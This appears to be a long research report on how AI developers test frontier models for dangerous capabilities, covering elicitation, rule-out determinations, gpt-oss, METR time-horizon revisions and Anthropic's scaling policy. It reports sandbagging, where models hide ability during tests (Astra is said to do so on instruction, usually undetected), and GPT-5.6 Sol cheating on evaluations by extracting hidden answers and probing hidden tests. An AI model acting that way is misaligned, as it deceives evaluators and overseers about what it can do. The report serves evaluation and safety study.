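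Few developers document how their elicitation compares with what attackers would attempt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50 percent for its justification that the two match. The company had acknowledged that others might put significantly more effort into elicitation than its own testers, but it had not said which methods it expected different attackers to use.

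### A model that acts differently in use

Suppose a developer wants to rule out that an AI agent could sabotage the company's own software. No human attacker is involved, so it isn't enough for testers to elicit more capability from the model than an attacker could. They have to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that they have. A failed test can therefore support the claim that people couldn't misuse an ability, while leaving open whether the model could use it on its own.

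A model that recognises tests and underperforms only in them would mislead misuse evaluations too. Goemans and colleagues treat sandbagging as less relevant to misuse, which is reasonable if the model behaves the same way for testers and for criminals. Redwood Research notes that capability evaluations often need both kinds of elicitation.

Testers who prompt a helpful-only model can argue that its training removed most of its reasons to underperform. For example, a general reluctance to discuss dangerous subjects would show up throughout that training, which would correct it. But a model could sandbag much more selectively. If it underperforms only on the few tasks that matter most, ordinary training may never correct the behaviour.

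Fine-tuning on the dangerous skill itself is a stronger check, but only if the model also underperforms on the training examples. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks split at random, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, the training gives it no reason to stop. The training also has to reward the model's best work. Human demonstrations may not show what that looks like, since a model may do better with strategies that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.

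*Exploration Hacking* (2026) also argues that failure after reinforcement learning strengthens the case that a model lacks a capability, though a model that recognises the training could still conceal its ability.

Testers can also try to show that sandbagging is unlikely. A model that sandbags might score suspiciously below the trend for its predecessors, or fail easy questions while it answers hard ones. Redwood Research judged that models at the time were not capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only version would be enough. That judgement no longer holds for the strongest models, since Astra could sandbag on instruction and usually escape detection. A developer now has to argue that the model is not inclined to sandbag, which is harder to test.

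Google DeepMind has published an inability argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and enough awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini lacks at least one of these. Lacking either would be enough if both really are necessary. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and about some of the ways it could fail.

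*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks an existing Google DeepMind case and lists two serious objections to its inability argument as unresolved. A model that is aware of its situation could recognise the test and change its behaviour, and tools, memory or accumulated context could give a deployed model stealth that the tested version lacked. The reworked case relies mainly on controls over the model, which neither objection defeats as directly, and it states that there are strong reasons to remove the inability argument altogether.

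### Methods that do not exist yet

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is close to optimal. They cite tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. In the original benchmark, the model exploited 5 percent of them. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. A tester who had used the original result to rule out this ability would have been wrong.

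The usual reply is that a rule-out can make a narrower claim. It only has to cover what a stated actor could elicit with stated resources before a stated date, as in the testing standard from *Position*. If the developer has stated these limits, the claim can exclude methods invented ten years later or methods only a state could afford. The narrower claim is also closer to what a release decision requires, since a company that controls access can retest the model and change its safeguards.

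Barnett and Thiergart accept this reply in part, agreeing that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit. But they deny that testers currently meet even this lower standard, and they think it extremely likely that evaluations miss important threats or elicit too little of a model's capability. Both sides agree that testing can't establish absolute upper bounds on capability. For misuse, they disagree mainly about whether today's testing is good enough to establish a limited upper bound.

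A rule-out limited to a stated period still requires a forecast, because new elicitation methods appear during that period. If the Naptime scaffold had appeared within the period, a narrow rule-out would have failed just as a general one would. A short period reduces this risk, and so does a threshold set well below the dangerous level, which the cyber template proposes as a margin for unexpected improvements. The template also suggests that evaluators follow public leaderboards and technical forums for new methods, though people who find a valuable method may keep it secret. The developer could state the remaining uncertainty as a probability, for instance that no actor of the stated kind has more than a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold before the period ends. The reliability of that figure would depend on the record of past forecasts behind it.

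Redwood Research reaches a similar position with a different argument. Its analysis covers only deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. To apply it in practice, a developer would treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeat the elicitation as methods improve. This works while the model remains on secure servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. Once the weights are public, the adversary may include the whole machine-learning research community, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer can build a red team to stand in for it.

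The reply is therefore strongest for a short-term rule-out about weak attackers and a model whose developer controls access. It is much weaker for an open release and offers little help with an autonomous model, because the doubt there is about the model's own methods. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose putting the burden of proof on developers in every case. Regulation would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if these were inadequate. Applied strictly today, this rule would stop a great deal of development, since Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified. Publishing the assumptions is the easier part to adopt, because it would show which assumptions a rule-out depends on even where nobody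 can yet prove them.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before release

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone could download and modify. OpenAI could not take them back if it had wrongly ruled out a dangerous capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls for elicitation testing before releases of this kind, because the provider will have no control afterwards.

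*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model. OpenAI assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

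The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. In early experiments, it fell furthest short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a web browser.

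They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. It remained below the expert level at finding faults in protocols. In cybersecurity, the training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without help.

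Other elicitation methods also helped little. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not improve performance on biology questions. In cybersecurity, training on successful examples and letting the model choose the best of several possible next actions each added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 percent on the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one who needs to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

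According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also concluded that the release would add little to what attackers could already do, because other open-weight models scored at or near the model's level on most biology tests. The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI had not fine-tuned the others in the same way. Wallace and colleagues still warned that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even if each one added little.

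A strength of the study is that few attackers could rival OpenAI's training methods, and building some of the biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. The researchers also checked whether an attacker could easily restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out before training. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as a similar model trained on twice as much biology data, so additional data might not bring quick gains. They still listed further training on the removed documents, better scaffolds and larger training sets as ways to get more from the model.

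The comparison with o3 is less secure because it supports a rule-out for gpt-oss only if OpenAI's earlier determination about o3 was correct, and o3 was close to the threshold in biology. METR (2025), which reviewed the study, noted that o3 had exceeded the expert level on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, so the case for a rule-out relied heavily on that one test. OpenAI partly addressed this by adding a new test with unpublished protocols, on which every model scored below the expert mark of 36.4 percent.

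OpenAI said it asked outsiders to review its methods because repeating the fine-tuning would have taken too many resources. METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined to apply a stronger scaffold to all the evaluations because it expected little further gain. METR made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six.

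METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed the remaining urgent item, clear criteria for High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outside readers can therefore see that the scores were low compared with o3's, but not how far they were from the thresholds.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR to consider an actor with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes it for others to use. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR said this process did not change its conclusions.

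The study provides the least support for the premise about future methods. Its threat model gives the attacker a budget but no end date, and the weights will remain available as scaffolds and training methods improve. Many of the cybersecurity failures came from general problems, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which better scaffolds might reduce. The model card describes the capture-the-flag results as likely lower bounds. The evidence supports ruling out the capability for the assumed attacker using the methods of August 2025, but it becomes less informative the longer people use the model.

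### A numerical example

The following numbers are invented. A model scores 35 percent on a test with a threshold, T, of 60 percent. Each tenfold rise in the inference budget adds 12 points, and a better scaffold adds 10. The attacker that the developer has in mind can afford ten times the testers' tokens and has the scaffold:

35 + 12 + 10 = 57 percent.

The rule-out holds by 3 points. A year later, the same money buys ten times more tokens, so the attacker has 100 times the testers' original budget:

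35 + 24 + 10 = 69 percent.

The rule-out now fails, although neither the model nor the attacker's spending has changed. If the price of tokens falls at a steady rate, the attacker's score rises 12 points a year and closes the 3-point gap in three months. For the rule-out to last a year, the attacker's score would need to start below 48 percent.

The calculation assumes that the gains from more tokens and from the scaffold add together, but they may not. For example, the scaffold might still add 10 points at the testers' original budget but change how much the model gains from more tokens.

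| Gain from each tenfold rise in tokens, with the scaffold | Attacker's score now | Attacker's score a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points (the gains overlap) | 51% | 57% |
| 12 points (the gains add) | 57% | 69% |
| 16 points (the gains reinforce each other) | 61% | 77% |

The rule-out holds for the whole year if the gains overlap, but if they reinforce each other, it is already wrong on the day the developer makes it. In practice, the gains overlapped for Astra on puzzle games, while some of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed reinforced each other in mathematics. A steady gain for each tenfold rise in computation is also an assumption, and extra computation barely helped gpt-oss on some tests.

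Testers can replace part of this guesswork with a measurement by running the scaffold and the larger budget together on at least a sample of the tasks. They would still need enough tasks, because with 100 independent tasks and a score of 35 percent, the standard error is about 4.8 points, more than the 3 points between the attacker and the threshold.

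## Does an earlier determination stand when a stronger method finds more?

In the numerical example, a rule-out became wrong within three months, although nobody had changed the model or made a mistake. Whether such a determination still stands depends on what the developer meant by it. A developer who says that a model has not reached a threshold may be recording what testers observed, making a claim about the model, claiming that the testers followed the required procedure, or justifying a decision about safeguards. A stronger result can make the claim about the model false without affecting the record of what testers observed.

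### Four meanings of a determination

A record of observation gives the model version, the methods and the score. If testers measured 35 percent, a different score from someone using a better scaffold next year doesn't make that record wrong. To correct it, someone has to show that the original test went wrong, for instance because a bug cut off the instructions or the testers ran a different model version from the one they named.

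A claim about the model covers every elicitation method that matters for the threat, so a single genuine success with one of those methods is enough to disprove a claim that it lacks the capability. If the claim had no time limit, it was false from the beginning, because the model had the capability all along. A claim with a time limit can expire without having been false. Suppose a developer claims that nobody with $10,000 to spend can get the model past the threshold before June. If somebody manages it in September, after prices have fallen, the claim was true while it applied, but the developer now needs a new one.

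A claim that testers followed procedure is true if they did what the policy, law or contract required at the time. If the requirement named a particular method, better methods invented afterwards don't affect whether the claim is true. If it called for the best methods available, people can still dispute which methods were available on the test date. Following the procedure is also separate from being right about the model, since testers can miss a capability despite obeying every rule, or correctly judge a model harmless after skipping half the required tests.

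Developers also base decisions on these determinations. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At a Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Ruling out High capability therefore lets OpenAI release a model without safeguards it would otherwise need. If a stronger method later finds that capability, the earlier determination no longer justifies omitting those safeguards.

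The table shows what happens to each meaning when a stronger method produces a genuine result at or above the threshold.

| Meaning | "Not reached" | "Cannot be ruled out" | "Reached" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of what testers observed | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Claim about the model | Fails, if the method is one the claim covers | Gives way to "reached", but was not false | Stands |
| Claim that testers followed the procedure | Stands, unless the procedure required the stronger method | Same | Same |
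| Ground for a decision | No longer justifies lighter safeguards | Justifies safeguards more firmly | Still justifies safeguards |

A finding of "reached" is the most durable of the three because one success is enough to establish it. Only evidence that the success was not genuine can overturn it, although a stronger result might show that the model has also passed the next threshold. "Cannot be ruled out" describes the state of the evidence, so later evidence can replace it without proving it wrong. If stronger tests find nothing, the developer may be able to rule the capability out, provided it can defend the assumptions this requires.

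A stronger result matters even if it stays below the threshold. If a better scaffold raises a score from 35 to 55 percent and the threshold is 60, the rule-out still stands, but the margin shrinks from 25 points to 5. The developer also learns that its first test missed 20 points. It should therefore be less confident in its other rule-outs that used the same methods, even though nobody has retested those models.

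### Reasonable at the time, and still in need of revision

Releasing a model without extra safeguards can be the right decision on the evidence available at the time, even if a stronger method later shows that the model was dangerous all along. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguards would cost 50, that releasing a dangerous model without them would do harm worth 1,000, and that testing has left a 2 percent chance that the model is dangerous. The expected harm from going without safeguards is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is less than 50, so it is reasonable for the developer to go without them. If a stronger method then shows that the model is dangerous, the expected harm rises to 1,000 and the developer should add the safeguards.

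The earlier decision is harder to defend if the developer could easily have discovered the danger. Suppose the stronger method already existed, cost 1 to run and would certainly have detected the danger. Running it, and adding safeguards only if they proved necessary, would have cost 1 + (0.02 × 50) = 2 on average, compared with 20 for releasing without testing or safeguards. Releasing without safeguards was still better than adding them without testing, but worse than testing first. A fair judgement of a past decision therefore depends on which methods people knew about and could afford at the time.

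A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a revised determination by adding classifiers, restricting access or withdrawing the model, although it can't undo what people have already done with it. After an open-weight release, the company can do much less. If a new method showed that gpt-oss had reached High after all, OpenAI could correct its published determination, warn defenders and be more careful with the next release, but it could not install a classifier on copies that run on other people's computers. Publishing the weights does make mistakes easier to discover, because anyone can keep retesting exactly the same model.

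A revision can also affect models that nobody has retested, because evaluators build new determinations on old ones. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max started from its earlier finding that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves beyond human control. METR concluded that the new model was such an increment, with no risk-relevant changes to its architecture, training incentives, or access to tools and resources. METR also measured the new model's abilities, so its conclusion did not depend on the earlier finding alone. But if stronger elicitation had overturned the finding about GPT-5, METR would have needed to reassess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The determination for gpt-oss similarly relies on the one for o3.

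### What changed between the two results

How a new result counts against an old determination depends on why it differs from the old result. A score depends on at least four things: the model, the elicitation, the tasks and the scoring (including any statistics used to produce the headline figure). The difference between two scores measures the effect of elicitation only if the other three stayed the same.

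If only the elicitation changed and the new score crosses the threshold, the old rule-out no longer holds, and every other rule-out that relied on the weaker method becomes less certain. If the model changed, the old determination may still be right about the old version, but the new version needs its own. If the tasks changed, the old ones may have represented the threat poorly. That can also overturn a rule-out, because the claim was about the threat and not about a particular set of tasks. If the scoring changed, evaluators have to work out which scoring is correct before drawing any conclusion about the model.

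METR's measurements of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show how several of these can change at once. In December 2025, METR estimated the model's 50 percent time horizon (the length of task it would complete half the time) at 289 minutes. A month later, METR (2026) re-measured the model and got 320 minutes.

The tasks and the testing software had both changed. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source system built by AISI. To separate the two changes, METR ran the old tasks on the new software, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 270 minutes. The estimate therefore fell by 19 minutes with the software change and rose by 50 with the new tasks.

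Even the 19 minutes may be due to chance, since repeated runs of the same test vary. Of five models that METR compared on the old tasks, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. METR attributes the revised horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and believes the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The revisions went in both directions. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

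In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistics. Its model of success has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50 percent time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. As METR (2026) explains, the old calculation included a penalty on large values of β, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve put the 50 percent point too far out. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones.

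Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, puts Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours after the correction. The estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. Neither model had become less capable, and elicitation had not become stronger or weaker.

If a developer had set a capability threshold at five hours on this measure (METR set no such threshold), Opus 4.5 would have been below it in December, above it in January and below it again in March. But METR's first estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, or roughly 2 to 21 hours, and all three estimates lie well inside it. None of them would have justified confidently placing the model on either side of five hours. In January, a main author on METR's time-horizon work warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

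Reasonable choices in the analysis can move the figure further than METR's correction did. METR tried altering the data for Opus 4.6 to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the 50 percent horizon by 40 percent, although METR found no sign that the model had memorised them and thought the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can matter. A threshold based on a time horizon would therefore need to specify the reliability level and the method of calculation as well as the number of hours.

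The scoring mattered even more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. METR got three estimates from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
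| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. The largest is also far beyond the range its tasks can measure, since METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable. Comparing an older model's horizon with the 270 hours for Sol would mostly show the effect of a scoring decision.

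METR nevertheless concluded that Sol does not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That conclusion therefore did not depend on choosing among the three figures. But the evidence for it has weaknesses, because OpenAI supplied part of it and the long-term trend is least useful for judging a model that departs from that trend.

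Checking runs more closely for cheating can also weaken findings that a model succeeded. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 percent of those scored as successes to be illegitimate. A "reached" determination could be overturned on review if it rested on a few such runs.

METR has tried changing only the elicitation. It ran GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, instead of its usual scaffolds. The new scaffolds might have needed more tokens, so when Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, METR (2026) repeated the measurement with 32 million. A retest like this can overturn an earlier result or strengthen it, but it strengthens the result only against the alternatives the testers tried.

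AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier version completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint (a version saved at a different point in training) completed it in 6 of 10. Because the model's name and the simulated network were the same, readers could easily mistake the higher success rate for the result of a better testing method.

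The increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself. Fisher's exact test gives about a 37 percent chance of a difference at least this large if both checkpoints had the same underlying success rate. Results on the second network, Cooling Tower, add to the evidence, because the earlier checkpoint never completed it and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one dated April, though these may not be the two that AISI tested.

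The earlier checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower, a network that simulates industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing sections. AISI noted that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A later success on Cooling Tower is consistent with that account, but would have contradicted a conclusion from the same ten attempts that the model lacked the capability.

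| Measurement | What changed | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | Tasks and testing software | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, March 2026 | Statistics | 5 h 20 min | About 4.9 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Scoring of cheating | 11.3 h | 71 h or over 270 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Version of the model | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |

None of the changes in the table is a clear case of stronger elicitation revealing more of the same model's ability. To identify such a case, testers can change one thing at a time, as METR did with its old tasks. If they change the scaffold, tasks and scoring together, they may correctly find that a model is dangerous but be unable to tell which earlier determinations the finding calls into question.

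Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) points out that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous capability and training the model to have it. A company could therefore respond to an unwelcome result from fine-tuning by saying that the testers had created a new model. This reply doesn't help much if the threat includes theft or open release, because the rule-out has to cover what attackers could make out of the weights. If they could do the same training, it doesn't matter whether we call the result elicitation or a new model. The reply has more force if the training needed data or computing power that no relevant attacker has.

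### Determinations that people questioned or revised

In the *Reflections*, published in May 2024, Anthropic said that nobody can guarantee that testing elicits all the relevant capabilities, because prompting and further training can always improve a model's performance. An internal team assigned to challenge Anthropic's evaluations had written about possible under-elicitation of its model Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic gave the team's comments to its board with the evaluation report and summarised them for the US Department of Commerce.

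In an October 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, posted on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and testers keep the best. Anthropic believed there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

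Anthropic listed the missing techniques among a few instances in which it had not met the full letter of its policy. Its claim about procedure was therefore at least partly wrong, but it stood by its claim about the models. The disclosure gave no new scores, so readers had to take Anthropic's word that the missing techniques would have made little difference. Both techniques were well known and took fairly few resources to use, unlike a method invented after the test. The models of the time may well have been far enough below the thresholds for the omission to be harmless, but the disclosure did not demonstrate that.

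The same review shows that strict procedure can conflict with strong elicitation. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their methods. It counted the delay as a breach, said the extra time had produced better evaluations, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

The next dispute was about which version of a model a company had tested. OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint of o1 for dangerous capabilities, then trained the model a little further before releasing it in December 2024. OpenAI considered the changes incremental and the earlier results still applicable. Critics replied that a company working this way could unknowingly release a model that had crossed a threshold after modest adjustments. They also argued that users would collectively try far more prompts than any evaluator,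 so evaluators needed an advantage, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

The objection about versions would apply even if every score was accurate, because the scores came from a different checkpoint. But the objection doesn't show that o1 had crossed any threshold, and raising it didn't require a stronger elicitation method. AISI's later experience with Mythos Preview supports the general worry, though the two versions of that model may have differed more than the two versions of o1 did.

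In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns a model's ability to automate AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the main risks from a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and to explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. If a stronger method later overturned the determination, Anthropic would already have done some of the work that crossing the threshold requires.

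The clearest formal revision is OpenAI's determination about Astra, which changed from "cannot be ruled out" on 7 August 2026 to Critical on 1 September. The first statement rested on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary.

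The evidence OpenAI published in September was closer to what the Critical threshold describes. That threshold concerns the exploitation of unknown flaws, whereas ExploitBench tests the exploitation of known ones. In the follow-up test with 20 recent flaws, OpenAI found that Astra had discovered and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In the expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of research Amelia Glaese told reporters that Astra could do this kind of work across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

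The published examples leave room for judgement. The threshold refers to many hardened critical systems, but OpenAI described one browser and one operating system in detail. OpenAI said it based its conclusion on the whole investigation.

The determination changed mainly because of new tasks and more evidence. OpenAI did not credit a better scaffold, a larger inference budget or fine-tuning. Expert testers can elicit more from a model than an automated benchmark does, so elicitation may also have become stronger, but the announcement does not separate this from the effect of more realistic targets. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work on Astra after a two-week pause in training, so the model may also have changed. OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether testers used the same version on both dates.

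The revision did not make the August determination wrong. Before it had better evidence, OpenAI had used that determination to justify isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. If OpenAI had announced a rule-out in August, the September findings would have contradicted it, and Astra might have spent those weeks under weaker controls.

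Astra was also still unreleased when OpenAI revised its determination. OpenAI released the model two days later, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026), as its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. No developer in these cases reclassified an already released model because stronger elicitation alone had found more. The Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's low score on buffer overflows without changing the model, but the earlier score was a benchmark result, not a formal determination.

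This doesn't show that old rule-outs were usually correct, because finding an error requires retesting the old model, and there are practical obstacles to that. When METR introduced its new task suite, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed significant scaffold changes, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

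## How do AI developers' safety frameworks set the strength of testing?

Whether a developer has to retest an old model, and how hard it has to try to elicit dangerous capabilities, depends first on its own safety framework. These frameworks are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. METR compared twelve of them in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds but only seven addressed elicitation, so at least two frameworks with thresholds did not address it.

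A company that intends to elicit a model's full capabilities must still decide which variant of the model to test, which attacker to assume, what methods and budget to use, how much margin to keep and when to test again. The strength of the tests depends on these choices. Anthropic's first policy set numbers for several of them, but the company has since removed nearly all of those numbers. Its reasons show how hard it is to set the strength of a test in advance.

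### Anthropic's early numbers

The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect in September 2023, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes testing practices that later versions removed. Anthropic had specified its evaluations in advance and run a full round every three months, or sooner if a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Testers were to use 1 percent of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer between the model and the threshold.

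Effective compute measures an improvement in performance by the increase in training compute that would have produced it, so it counts better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. If a model had just cleared the sixfold buffer, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold (6 ÷ 4).

That remainder is small compared with what elicitation can add. Davidson and colleagues measured improvements in a very similar unit, and most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a factor of 5. One such technique, discovered just after a test, could use up most of the buffer before the model had grown at all. The comparison is rough because the gains varied so much between benchmarks, but it suggests that a sixfold buffer left less room for better elicitation than it seems to.

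A different weakness of the 1 percent rule was that it fixed how much Anthropic spent, which is a poor guide to elicitation strength. Toolformer improved a lot with very little fine-tuning, and ARC Prize's more expensive runs of Astra scored lower than the cheaper ones.

In its review of the first year, which also disclosed the missing elicitation techniques, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict a buffer with any confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It had also replaced the policy's autonomy tasks with ones it thought better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

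Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping the numbers. Testing every three months had pushed teams to run evaluations often when they should have been improving them. Specific methods could go out of date, and tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or set off safeguards too early. The science of evaluation was also too immature for anyone to determine how large a buffer should be.

The last reason is convincing, since nobody could have justified choosing six over three or twenty. The case for removing every number is weaker, because even a minimum that soon becomes outdated can reveal that a team skipped the basics, and outsiders can check it more easily than a general promise to try hard.

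### Version 2 and the burden of proof

Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, let the company choose its tests but made it responsible for showing that they were good enough. The March 2025 edition (Anthropic, 2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". To do so, it needed a convincing account of the likely threats, tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, adequate elicitation, and an informal forecast of how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round of testing.

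Anthropic had to show that researchers could not elicit sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources for their findings to indicate what realistic attackers could achieve. Testers had to assume that attackers might get around the safeguards or steal the weights, so they had to test a model without the safety training that could hide its abilities. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to do basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

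Anthropic would repeat the full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute on relevant automated tests or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic set the second threshold in months because it had no way to measure that progress directly. The rule covered both existing and new models, so an old model could become due for retesting without further training.

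Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether the evidence was sufficient. If it was not, Anthropic had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. A low score on a weak test was therefore not enough to justify lighter safeguards. Anthropic first used the safeguards required for models past the threshold in May 2025, and later described this as a precaution taken while it was still unsure whether its models had passed it.

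How much protection this gave depended on how terms such as "surprising" and "widely accessible" were interpreted. A company that had missed an improvement like the Naptime scaffold could call it surprising, while a critic could reply that better scaffolds appear all the time. Anthropic defined "widely accessible" as within reach of a moderately resourced group, without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. This definition suits a threshold about science graduates but is less suited to CBRN-4, which concerned help for state weapons programmes that may well have confidential information.

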